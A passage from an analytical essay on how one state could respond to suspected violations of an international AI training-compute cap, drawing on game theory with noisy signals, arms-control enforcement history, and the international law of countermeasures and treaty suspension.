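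The policy also depends on both sides moving at the same time. In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), where the players take turns, neither tit-for-tat nor win-stay-lose-shift corrects errors when both players use it. Governments also usually act in turn, with one spending weeks deciding how to respond to the other.

### When the accused has nothing to atone for

A spiral of retaliation can start with two kinds of mistake. In an error of action, a side does something it did not intend, as when a company in B exceeds the cap without its government's permission. In an error of perception, B stays within the cap but A thinks B has exceeded it. The two errors may look the same to A, but they need different remedies.

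Contrition works well for errors of action. Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player who knows that it defected by mistake accepts the other side's retaliation without answering it. If B's company breaks the cap in round 2, A retaliates in round 3 while B goes back to cooperating. Both cooperate in round 4, so each side has defected only once. B gains nothing by cheating on purpose, because A retaliates as promptly as it would under ordinary tit-for-tat.

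Contrition does not help if A misreads B's cooperation. A retaliates in round 3, believing it is justified. B knows that it kept the cap, so it has nothing to atone for, sees A's move as unprovoked, and retaliates in round 4. A still thinks B broke the cap first and treats this as another offence. The two keep alternating just as they would under tit-for-tat.

The next table compares the policies. The averages are what a player would get by exploiting each policy over a long match without errors. A player who simply cooperated would get 3.

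| Policy | After one false alarm | Constant defector's average | Alternating defector's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Both take turns retaliating until another error | 1 | 2.5 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one in three | About two retaliations in all | 2.33 | 3 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Same as tit-for-tat | 1 | 2.5 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | No retaliation | 1 | 4 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | One retaliation, one round of mutual defection, then cooperation | 3 | 2.25 |

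Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared three of these remedies using tournaments, mathematical analysis and simulations in which successful policies spread. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players who had not adapted to noise. Against players who had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat was even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Win-stay-lose-shift was not robust. Signorino, writing about security and trade between states, also found contrite tit-for-tat generally among the best performers.

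These results support contrition for A and B only in part, because the noise that Wu and Axelrod describe consists of random errors in carrying out a choice, which a player can discover for itself. B's government may find out that one of its companies exceeded the cap, but it cannot learn from its own records that an American analyst has mistaken its chatbot service for a training run. Other proposed fixes have the same limit. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) offers a rule that corrects errors without using chance and resists repeated exploitation, but it derives its main results for players who make mistakes in acting and none in perceiving.

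If A learns that its signal was wrong, contrition can repair its error of perception. A can then treat its own retaliation as a mistake and accept B's retaliation without responding again. To learn of the error, A needs a way to hear B's explanation and check it, as American officials did in 1973 when they asked about the Soviet silos. Players in the game are severely handicapped because they can communicate only by cooperating or defecting, but two governments with a private channel can avoid this limit.

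Communication matters even more if the same misreading keeps happening. Most of these models treat each error as unrelated to the last, but the American formula for Soviet explosions was wrong in the same direction at test after test. If A's method consistently mistakes a legal activity for a forbidden one, A will see two or more defections in a row, and tit-for-two-tats will not protect B. Under generous tit-for-tat, A would still retaliate about two-thirds of the time. A has to correct the method, because changing the retaliation policy cannot solve this.

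Short of that, A can use what it knows about B's habits. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) describes tournaments in which 5 per cent of moves went wrong. A program called DBS had the best median score over 50,000 such tournaments. It models the other player's behaviour and tries to distinguish noise from a real change, which is easiest when the other player is predictable. If B has always declared its large training runs in advance, A has some reason to treat one odd signal as an error. But a clever violator would try to build up such a record before cheating.

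No policy removes the conflict altogether. Jonathan Bendor's 1993 article *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* examined broad classes of policies and found that imperfect monitoring creates a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit. Noise helped some policies that never defect first, so it does not always hurt cooperation. But to forgive more false alarms, A will usually have to let more real violations pass.

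### People playing with errors

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied how people, rather than computer programs, play the game. For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, published in 2012, they recruited 384 people at a Harvard laboratory. After every round, the game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing, and in most sessions the computer had a 1 in 8 chance of reversing a player's move. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move. They saw the other player's resulting move, but not whether that player had intended it.

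Players cooperated by paying a cost to give the other player a benefit. In sessions where the benefit was four times the cost, players kept cooperating after their partner's first defection 66 per cent of the time when there were errors, compared with 42 per cent when there were none. Many said afterwards that they had attributed the first defection to chance.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the players' policies, then simulated how much each policy would earn against that mix of players. The table covers the sessions with the fourfold benefit and the 1 in 8 error rate.

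| Policy | Share of players | Expected points per game |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-two-tats | 20% | 29.67 |
| Tit-for-tat | 7% | 29.01 |
| Defecting for good after any defection | 4% | 23.99 |
| Always defecting | 23% | 21.04 |

Waiting for a second defection before retaliating was the best policy that anyone used, though it earned only about 2 per cent more than tit-for-tat. Never forgiving reduced earnings by more than that. Games lasted about eight rounds on average, so the weaknesses of tit-for-tat had less time to show than they would in a long relationship.

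In theory, a player who alternated between defecting and cooperating could have exploited those who waited before retaliating, but nobody seems to have done this to any noticeable extent. Defecting first and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any policy people used, but players did not adopt that either. Perhaps they had not had time to discover it, and an intelligence service with years to study its rival would be a tougher opponent.

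Leniency also depended on how much there was to gain. When the benefit of cooperation was only one and a half times its cost, players cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds, and always defecting earned the most. Even when the benefit was four times the cost, 16 per cent of players defected in more than 85 per cent of their rounds. They hardly ever tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that it would have earned them more. Two suspicious governments could likewise cooperate too rarely to learn that it would benefit them.

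Another team later repeated the experiment successfully, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replications. But the experiment tests only one of A's problems, because the players knew what the other person had done and were unsure only whether it was deliberate. A may not know whether there was a training run at all.

### Matching a push

In the prisoner's dilemma every defection is the same size, so a spiral of retaliation can last a long time but cannot grow, whereas real responses can get stronger. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) reported an experiment in which six pairs of people took turns pressing on each other's fingers. A machine first pressed on one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of a 25-gram object. The researchers told each participant to press back exactly as hard as the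 other had just pressed. Neither knew what instructions the other had.

Although everyone was trying to respond proportionally, the force rose by an average of 38 per cent at every turn. After eight turns it had increased by 3.2 newtons, to more than ten times its starting level.

A second experiment with 12 people showed why. They pressed too hard when they used a finger to reproduce a force they had just felt, but were much more accurate when they controlled the force with a joystick. The brain predicts the sensation that the body's own movements will cause and weakens it, so a push feels only about half as strong to the person producing it.

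The experiment shows how small a bias can cause a spiral, though nobody should expect a trade ministry to overshoot by 38 per cent. A government knows the reasons for its own response and the restraint behind it, but mostly sees the damage from the other side's. If each government overshoots by just 10 per cent, the response will more than double in eight turns. If each instead aims for 90 per cent of what it thinks it suffered, and hits that target, the response will shrink by more than half. This is another argument for answering at slightly less than full strength, especially when the two sides have no agreed way to measure a response.

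### Reciprocity in real crises

Plain reciprocity does better in historical studies than in models with noise. Paul Huth's *Extended Deterrence and the Prevention of War* (1988) covers 58 cases between 1885 and 1984 in which one state threatened another and a third tried to deter the attack. Deterrence was more likely to succeed when the defender roughly matched the attacker's military moves. Being firm but flexible in negotiations also helped, and the local balance of military forces mattered too.

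In *Influence Strategies, Success, and War* (1979), Russell Leng and Hugh Wheeler compared governments that bullied, appeased or reciprocated in 20 crises of the twentieth century. Reciprocating was the most effective way to avoid a diplomatic defeat without going to war. In *Interstate Crisis Behavior, 1816–1980* (1993), Leng studied 40 crises and again found that reciprocity did better than bullying. In Leng's account, a government that reciprocates well shows early on that it will not give way to threats, and then offers some cooperation of its own to see whether the other side responds.

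This evidence is hard to interpret mainly because governments choose their policies. Matching an opponent's moves is easier for a strong state and against a moderate opponent, so some of the policy's success may come from those circumstances. Researchers can adjust for circumstances they can measure, such as the size of armies, but a government's determination is much harder to measure.

These crises also largely involved troop movements, ultimatums and other acts that both sides could see, and they ended within weeks or months. Reciprocity may work well in such conditions and still fail in a long relationship with many doubtful signals. The crisis studies give A reason to respond to clear violations promptly and in proportion, but they offer much less guidance about the data centre with the unexplained power use.

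### Where the game stops resembling A and B

Unlike the players in the tournaments, A and B may have different payoffs. Suppose B has much better training methods, so that it loses only 1 point instead of 3 from a retaliatory run by A. B would gain 2 points by breaking the cap and lose 1 when A responded, so cheating would leave it 1 point ahead even though tit-for-tat is a proportional response. To deter B, A would have to respond more strongly, respond for longer, or target something else that B cared about.

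The payoffs also stay the same in every round. In the standard game, a tit-for-tat player can deter cheating only if the temptation payoff is no more than 6. Above that, even a patient opponent does better by cheating every other round than by always cooperating. A discovery that made large training runs far more valuable could push the payoff past this limit, and one government might know about the discovery before the other did. The discovery could also convince both governments that the contest would soon be over. If either put the chance of another round below two in three, the threat of retaliation would no longer be enough to deter it.

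In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who return to cooperation get 3 points each, just as they did before. But a state that exceeds the cap and then returns to it still has the model it trained, and may be able to use it to get further ahead. A mistaken retaliation can therefore have lasting effects. Suppose A misreads the power use at B's data centre as a breach and trains a model above the cap in reply, and B then does the same. Even if both governments discover the error, apologise and return to the limit, each will still have a model above the cap, which neither had before.

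## Cancelling the violator's gain or adding a penalty

If B trains a forbidden model, A can try to cancel B's advantage or to leave B worse off than if B had kept to the cap. Fred Iklé, the strategist who asked what a state should do after detecting a violation, thought that threatening only to cancel the advantage would deter very little.

Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the American research institute RAND, started from the premise that the risk of detection does not deter a violator who expects to gain even if caught. The study examined four possible consequences of a violation: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and military measures that go beyond restoring it. Iklé's better-known article of January 1961, "After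 Detection—What?", dealt with a proposed ban on nuclear tests.

Iklé expected little from world opinion because the public forgets quickly. Political and economic sanctions might worry a cautious government but would have less effect on an adventurous one, and the injured state might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. That left the military measures. According to Roberts, Iklé called the milder kind "restorative" and summed up the violator's view of them as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The violator gets ahead if nobody notices the violation, and otherwise only returns to where it would have been without the agreement.

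Punitive measures go beyond cancelling the violator's gain. The injured state would treat the violation as evidence of hostile intentions, stop relying on negotiated restraint and spend more on its own forces, which might leave the violator weaker in the long run. Iklé warned that this required a "double sacrifice" from the punishing state, which would have to pay for the extra weapons and risk a faster arms race. The Reagan administration later chose the narrower aim of denying Moscow the benefits of its violations.

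Restoration would also be harder for A than it sounds. If A has observed the cap for three years, ending its restraint won't recover the time it could have spent building larger models. If B started cheating in the second year, it has a head start.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose B would gain G by cheating, and A catches it with probability p. If A responds by cancelling the gain exactly, B keeps G whenever it escapes detection and otherwise breaks even, so its expected profit is (1 − p)G. This is above zero unless detection is certain. To remove the profit, A must add a penalty F that satisfies

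pF ≥ (1 − p)G, or F ≥ G(1 − p)/p

The table shows what this means when G is 100.

| Chance of catching B | B's expected profit if A only cancels the gain | Extra penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 25 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 300 |

The relevant probability is the chance that A both detects the breach and acts on it. Iklé's article warns that good inspectors will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". If A would detect 80 per cent of breaches but B thinks A would act on only half of those, p is 40 per cent and the extra penalty rises from 25 to 150.

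The formula assumes that B would be no worse off without the agreement than with it. Iklé's remark about heads and tails depends on the same assumption, which is often false. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the collapse of cooperation can itself be a penalty. If B expects the cap to be worth 300 points over the coming years, and believes that A would abandon it for good after a breach, the prospect of that loss is enough to deter B even when the chance of detection is only 25 per cent. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) treats imposing a cost and withdrawing a benefit alike, since both make cheating less attractive. Restoration is therefore a weak threat mainly against a state that never valued the limit, or that signed it intending to cheat.

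Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that the penalty must be at least as large as what the violator could have gained, and that the harm to the victim is irrelevant to deterrence. If a forbidden model is worth 100 to B but does only 30 worth of damage to A, a response equal to the damage leaves B 70 ahead even if A catches it every time. A may have no legal right to impose a penalty large enough to deter B, because international law does not allow punitive countermeasures and world trade rules limit retaliation to the equivalent of the harm.

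### The cost of punishing an innocent state

So far A has never punished B by mistake. Let f be the probability that it does so when B is complying, and let L be everything B loses when A responds, including both the cancelled gain and the penalty. A complying B then expects to lose fL, while a cheating B expects to get G − pL. Complying is at least as good for B if

L ≥ G/(p − f)

The alarm system in the earlier example goes off for 90 per cent of breaches and 10 per cent of innocent sites. The false alarms weaken deterrence because B risks punishment even if it complies. If A retaliates after every alarm, L therefore has to be 125, compared with 111 if there were no false alarms, and an innocent B loses 12.5 points on average. If the system went off equally often for guilty and innocent sites, no penalty would deter B.

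Downs adds that a mistaken penalty can provoke counter-retaliation and start a spiral. Downs thinks it is better to raise the penalty and demand more evidence before imposing it than to limit the damage by lowering the penalty. If A waits for a second, independent alarm, it catches 81 per cent of breaches and wrongly punishes 1 per cent of innocent sites. The loss needed to deter B is still 125 points, because the gap between these two rates is the same as with one alarm (0.81 − 0.01 = 0.9 − 0.1), but an innocent B now expects to lose only 1.25 points.

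This works only because the alarms are accurate. If an alarm caught 25 per cent of breaches and also went off for 10 per cent of innocent sites, A would have to make B lose 667 points. If A waited for two such alarms, B would have to lose about 1,900. Few governments would believe a threat of that size, since A would suffer from carrying it out and from whatever B did next. Better monitoring would help A more than a harsher threat. Downs also notes that when a leader waits for more evidence, opponents at home can accuse the leader of ignoring violations. To avoid that accusation, some leaders will retaliate for a breach that never happened.

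Another reason to keep penalties below the maximum is to let governments break the rules in an emergency. Downs and David Rocke's 1995 book, *Optimal Imperfection?*, tried to explain why the world's main trade agreement had such weak enforcement for decades. As Downs summarises the argument, governments wanted free trade most of the time but knew they might badly need to protect an industry in a severe recession. They could not say in advance exactly when, and a clause allowing violations on demand would have invited abuse. So they chose penalties high enough to discourage routine cheating but low enough for a desperate government to accept.

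A and B might want similar room for emergencies, but exceeding the cap could do greater and more lasting harm than breaking a trade commitment. A tariff imposed in a recession does limited harm to the other side, and the government can remove it later. B would be most tempted to exceed the cap after discovering that a larger training run would bring a decisive advantage. A penalty low enough for B to accept at that point would fail to deter the breach that A most needs to prevent.

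### Whether to punish at all

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that violations are seldom the calculated gambles assumed above. They assume that states generally try to keep their agreements, but admit that nobody can prove this or the opposite. Governments put years of work into a treaty, shape it to suit their interests and then hand it to officials who follow rules by habit. Chayes and Chayes attribute most apparent violations to ambiguous wording, a government's inability to do what it promised, or the time that large changes take.

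Chayes and Chayes give an American example of ambiguity. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned tests of "components" of such a system. A legal unit in the Defense Department conscientiously checked each test against detailed internal rules and concluded that the devices were too weak, or otherwise too limited, to count as components. But the rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis.

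Weak capacity is most obvious in poor countries. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it covered, and most of the others lacked the expertise to do so. Rich states also struggle to control private companies. Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, though both governments were trying to prevent such exports.

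Punishment does little about causes like these. Chayes and Chayes prefer to clarify the rules, give technical and financial help, and make each state's conduct easier to see. They would also keep asking the accused state to explain itself. An innocent explanation holds up under this questioning, but a state without one must eventually comply or openly defy the agreement. Chayes and Chayes reserve coercion for "egregious cases".

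Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good and that states rarely punish each other, but they think this is weak evidence about whether punishment is needed. They compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. Both orchestras make very few mistakes, so the board member concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music. States also choose which commitments to make, and they may comply with most treaties because most require little more than they would have done anyway.

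The researchers define a treaty's depth as the size of the change it demands. In their model of a trade agreement, two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent. As the required cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. A threat to suspend the treaty for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even a threat to suspend it forever cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

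Several arms treaties fit the argument. SALT II, the second Soviet-American agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed the total number of warheads to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, much as both sides already planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its signatories broke it repeatedly. Japan's cruiser *Atago*, for example, was 20 per cent larger than announced. The treaties that cut nuclear and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War are harder to explain, because they made deep cuts with little formal enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was disappearing, so its old behaviour is a misleading baseline. This reply is less convincing for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Moscow signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union collapsed.

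Downs later reported that only ten of 50 environmental agreements specified a sanction or a procedure for imposing one. He also found a strong correlation (0.74) between the strength of an agreement's enforcement and its depth, meaning the change in behaviour that followed it. Downs calls the measure of depth crude. The correlation also can't show that enforcement caused the change, because governments that were eager to act may have accepted both strict rules and strict penalties. States may still expect a penalty that a treaty doesn't mention, and Koremenos (2014) finds that governments can have good reasons for leaving punishment out of the text.

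Both camps use the case of oil tankers. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could measure it, and tankers discharged several times the legal amount. In 1978 governments began requiring new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, to keep it from mixing with the oil. Compliance was almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes attribute this to the rule being easy for port officials to check. Downs and colleagues point out that a port could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, because the easier a violation is to detect, the smaller the penalty needs to be. When A's chance of catching B rises from 25 to 80 per cent, the extra penalty in the earlier table falls from 300 to 25.

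### Iklé's question forty years later

Roberts revisited Iklé's article in 2001 and found that the problem it described had changed much less than the world had. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures. Many had their own inspectors or a forum for complaints, and the UN Security Council had become the last resort for enforcement. Governments had also learned more about sanctions, and an American negotiator credited sanctions with helping to bring North Korea to an agreement on its nuclear programme in 1994.

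But Roberts found few cases in which a determined violator had returned to compliance without a change of regime. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, had dismissed the Standing Consultative Commission as a "diplomatic carpet" for sweeping violations under. The Security Council was united against Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War of 1991, then divided when some members wanted to resume the oil trade. Iraq proved a more complicated example than Roberts could have known, because American inspectors who searched the country after the invasion of 2003 found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Other countries had therefore gone on punishing Iraq partly for weapons it no longer had.

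The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk is an exception to this pessimism. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward, and this one stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Moscow eventually admitted the violation and corrected it. Chayes and Chayes present this as a success for persistent questioning, but by their own account the United States had also tied progress on future agreements to the radar. They also report that some observers blamed Washington's earlier failure to object when the Soviet Union put radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, where their legality was debatable.

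The penalty formula also works badly for violations like the radar. During the Cold War, Roberts explains, American officials had to distinguish cheating that changed the military balance from cheating that only cast doubt on Soviet honesty. Chayes and Chayes think none of the alleged Soviet violations threatened the security interests the treaties protected. If the military gain is close to zero, the penalty under the formula is too. But Iklé thought a violation should also change the injured state's view of its rival, and a state that ignores small violations may encourage larger ones.

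In an article from the early 1980s, Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, complained that quibbling over legal trivia was distracting Washington from asking what two decades of arms control had done to American military strength. A state can also make the opposite mistake of treating every breach as a test of will and giving up a useful limit over a trivial one.

Agreements with many members have a further difficulty, because a violation may threaten only a few of them. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's. If a small state broke a worldwide AI limit by training a model that threatened only its neighbour, other members might sympathise strongly with the neighbour but do little to help it.

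### Which AI breaches call for a penalty

The managerial view fits the technical breaches best. If a university has a few chips over the limit, a correction gives A everything a penalty would. A should still record each such breach and raise it privately.

It also fits a dispute over whether post-training counts towards the cap, at least at first, because A and B can settle the meaning for future runs without deciding who was right. But Downs cautions that negotiators often leave a term vague because they tried and failed to agree on it, so further talks may fail for the same reason. A state that cheated on purpose will also claim that the rule was unclear. B's confusion is more believable if it asked about post-training before the run than if it raised the question only after A found out.

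A breach by a private company is the closest parallel to the capacity problem, since the cap binds governments but companies may do the training. B's government might not have known about the run. But a state that can host frontier training presumably has the resources to inspect a few dozen large data centres, and how closely it watches them depends partly on how much it wants to know. A could reasonably accept ignorance as an excuse once, help B improve its oversight, and treat a second breach as B's own.

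When A detects unexplained power use at a data centre, it does not yet know which view applies. An inspection is useful under both, because it lets an innocent B clear itself and raises the chance of catching a guilty one. If B refuses every form of access, including those that would protect its secrets, an innocent explanation becomes less likely.

The enforcement view better fits a large, deliberate and concealed run. B would have broken the cap because it expected to profit, and neither clearer wording nor technical help would change that. A therefore needs to impose a loss on B that exceeds the model's value to B by enough to account for the chance that A would never have found out.

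Whether B intended the breach should affect only the penalty. A model that a company trained by mistake is as capable as one that a government trained in secret, so A has reason to want the advantage cancelled in either case. B could cancel it by locking the model away under joint supervision, which would also be good evidence that the breach was an accident.

A fixed cap also becomes more restrictive over time. If developers in both countries plan no run above 5 × 10²⁵ operations in the first year, a limit of 10²⁶ doesn't constrain them, and both will comply without any threat. Once they have the chips and money for runs of 10²⁷, the same limit holds them to a tenth of the compute they could use. Several years of perfect compliance before that point would give A very little evidence about whether B will keep to the cap once it restricts B's developers.

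## What international law permits in response to a violation

The law may not let A impose a loss large enough to deter B. In the earlier example, deterring B would take a loss of at least 100 points, but the legal limit on A's response starts from the damage to A, which was only 30 points.

A court may never rule on the matter, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states accept its authority. A still has practical reasons to stay within the law. Its allies are more likely to support a lawful response, and B has a weaker excuse for treating such a response as a new offence. A has four main lawful ways to respond.

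| Route | Must B have broken the law? | What A may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure | Yes | Break an obligation to B for a time | Demand, notice, proportionality, no force |
| Suspension or termination for material breach | Yes, and on an essential provision | Stop observing the treaty, or end it | Formal notice, normally of three months |
| Withdrawal clause | No | Leave the treaty | Whatever notice the clause requires |
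| Retorsion | No | Do something unfriendly but lawful | A must not have promised B otherwise |

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that the law permits a state to take in response to another state's unlawful act, in order to end that act. For example, if a treaty required A and B to exchange data on their large computing sites, A might withhold its data after B trained a forbidden model.

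The *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (International Law Commission, 2001) set out the rules. The Commission is a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly. Its Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them. Article 22 recognises countermeasures as a justification for an otherwise unlawful act, and Articles 49 to 54 set the conditions that countermeasures must meet.

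A must first call on B to stop the violation and repair the harm. It must also tell B that it has decided to take countermeasures, and it must offer to negotiate. A can take all these steps at about the same time. If a warning would let B escape the countermeasures, for instance by moving its money out of A's banks, A can take urgent temporary measures before giving notice.

A's countermeasure may only suspend obligations that A owes to B. Where possible, A should choose a measure that lets it resume those obligations later, and it must stop once B has complied. A may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or the immunity of diplomats, or ignore a procedure for settling the dispute. Because force is excluded, some draft AI treaties rely on self-defence instead. If B has ended the violation and the case is before a court that can make binding decisions, A must suspend its countermeasures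 while B cooperates with the court.

A countermeasure may put pressure on B to comply but may not punish it. Iklé's punitive measures would therefore not qualify as countermeasures, and A would need some other legal basis for them. Pressure and punishment are hard to distinguish in practice because pressure also works by harming B's interests. The clearest sign of punishment is that A keeps up the pressure after B has stopped the violation and repaired the harm.

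A could still take countermeasures after B finished its training run. The Commission allows countermeasures to secure reparation as well as to stop a continuing violation, since otherwise a state would be safe from them as soon as its unlawful act ended. B would still have the model, and A could press B to delete it or lock it away.

A countermeasure is lawful only if B has actually broken the law, and A's sincere belief that it did is not enough. The Commission says that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril" if its accusation turns out to be wrong. After two independent alarms about the data centre, the probability of a breach was about 81 per cent. If A then suspended a binding cap as a countermeasure, there would be a nearly one in five chance that A was the only state in violation, in which case B could lawfully take countermeasures against A.

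Waiting also carries a legal risk, because a state that knows of a violation and does nothing about it for long enough may lose the right to complain. International law sets no general deadline, but A can reduce the risk by raising the matter early. A does not have to accuse B in public, since even a spoken complaint can count as notice of a claim.

### An airline and a river

Countermeasures must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account how serious the violation was and what rights were at stake.

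The *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978) arose from a dispute over a 1946 agreement governing flights between France and the United States. In 1978 Pan American Airlines announced that it would resume flights from the American west coast to Paris, with passengers changing to a smaller plane in London. France said the agreement did not allow this. The text covered changes of plane inside the two countries but did not mention changes in a third country. Pan American flew anyway, and French police intervened when its plane landed.

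The United States responded with an order that would have stopped Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The two governments then agreed to arbitration, and the United States cancelled the order before it took effect.

The order would have cost the French side more than the French refusal cost Pan American, but all three arbitrators found that the United States had been entitled to issue it. They thought that comparing the companies' losses was not enough because the dispute also involved a principle, and the French interpretation could have affected US policy under its air agreements with many other countries. The arbitrators acknowledged that neither side had given them enough evidence to measure proportionality, so they could make only a "very approximative appreciation" of it. One of them, Paul Reuter, agreed with the legal reasoning but had serious doubts that the order was proportionate.

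So A may be able to count more than 30 points of damage by arguing that a secret training run also undermined a principle on which its other agreements depend. But B could use the same reasoning to justify its own retaliation, and a test this loose does little to help two hostile governments agree on the size of a response. The arbitrators recognised the danger of escalation and urged states to use countermeasures with moderation, counting on the other side's good sense rather than its weakness.

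The second dispute was about a system of dams and locks that Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build on the Danube at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and later abandoned its part. In October 1992 Czechoslovakia put a substitute scheme into operation, which diverted between 80 and 90 per cent of the river's water on that stretch into a canal on Czechoslovak territory.

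In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Hungary had broken the treaty by abandoning the work, but that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river was not a lawful countermeasure because it was disproportionate. Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water, with continuing effects on the area's ecology. The court did not calculate each side's losses. The Commission concludes from this case that proportionality depends on the kind of right affected as well as the amount of harm.

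The American order concerned the same agreement and routes as the French refusal, and a signature was enough to cancel it. Under the Danube scheme, one state seized a resource in response to another's refusal to build. The contrast suggests that A would be safest responding within the same agreement, but the law doesn't require this. The Commission rejected such a rule partly because the injured state may be unable to respond in kind, or the violation may be one that no state should copy.

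Hungary also announced in May 1992 that it was ending the treaty, partly because Czechoslovakia was building the substitute scheme. The court called this premature because building the canal broke no obligation. Czechoslovakia acted unlawfully only when it diverted the water five months later. By the same logic, B would not violate a cap on training by importing 100,000 chips, even if it meant to use them for a forbidden run. If A abandoned a binding cap at that point, A would be the first to break it. Drafters can avoid this problem by limiting chips as well, as Scher and colleagues do in their draft agreement.

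### Suspension, withdrawal and retorsion

A countermeasure leaves the treaty in force. If A wants to be released from the treaty, it can invoke Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which covers material breach. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states through their general practice.

A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. When one party to a two-state treaty commits such a breach, the other may suspend the treaty, wholly or partly, or end it. It must normally give three months' notice and, if the accused state objects, seek a peaceful settlement. It can act sooner in cases of special urgency.

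Under a literal reading of the definition, whether a breach is material depends on how important the provision is, not how badly the state violated it. A run that exceeded the compute cap by two per cent after a hardware fault might therefore qualify, since the cap is central to the agreement, while a run declared ten days late probably would not. A refusal to admit inspectors could also be material if the agreement depended on inspection. A and B could avoid an argument by listing in advance which violations would justify suspension.

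Many arms control treaties also have a withdrawal clause, which usually lets a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, even if the other party has done nothing wrong. The United States used such a clause to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002. It did not rely on a Russian violation, but wanted to build defences against missiles from other countries. It used a similar clause to leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it.

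A state that withdraws from a treaty must keep to it until the notice period ends. That period is typically three or six months, which is short compared with the time it takes to build up a nuclear arsenal but long compared with an AI training run. B's data centre could complete a training run of twice the cap in sixty days, so it could finish three during a six-month notice period while A was still bound. A would need another legal ground to respond sooner.

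Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation, such as cutting off voluntary aid or recalling an ambassador. A can use it without a prior violation, proof or notice, and the proportionality rule for countermeasures does not apply. For example, A could publish its estimate of B's training run or end a joint research programme that it had never promised to continue. Whether an act is retorsion depends on A's obligations to the country it targets. A ban on chip sales to B is retorsion if A is free to choose its customers, but it needs a legal justification if A has promised B open trade.

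### New START

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 2010, or New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It also allowed each side 18 inspections a year and required regular data exchanges. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), in the American Journal of International Law, describes how the system broke down.

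The United States and Russia paused inspections under the New START treaty in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its sites from inspection, complaining that visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of America. In November, Russia called off a meeting of the joint commission that handled such complaints, four days before it was due to start. In January 2023 the State Department found that Russia had violated the treaty by refusing inspections and by failing to meet, but neither violation concerned the number of warheads.

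On 21 February 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START but not withdrawing. The Russian Foreign Ministry gave two legal grounds. It accused the United States of material breach, and it argued that American efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia were a fundamental change of circumstances, which is a separate and very narrow ground for suspending a treaty. *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports that Russia required the United States to stop supporting Ukraine before it would resume treaty activities. That demand went far beyond the treaty's terms.

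Russia promised to stay within the numerical limits until the treaty expired and to keep giving notice of missile launches. The United States replied that it had committed no breach, so the suspension was invalid and Russia was still bound. Each time Russia failed to provide information the treaty required, it committed another violation. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists the four American measures that followed.

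| Date in 2023 | What the United States did | What Russia had done |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March | Withheld its twice-yearly data on nuclear forces | Confirmed that it would not provide its own |
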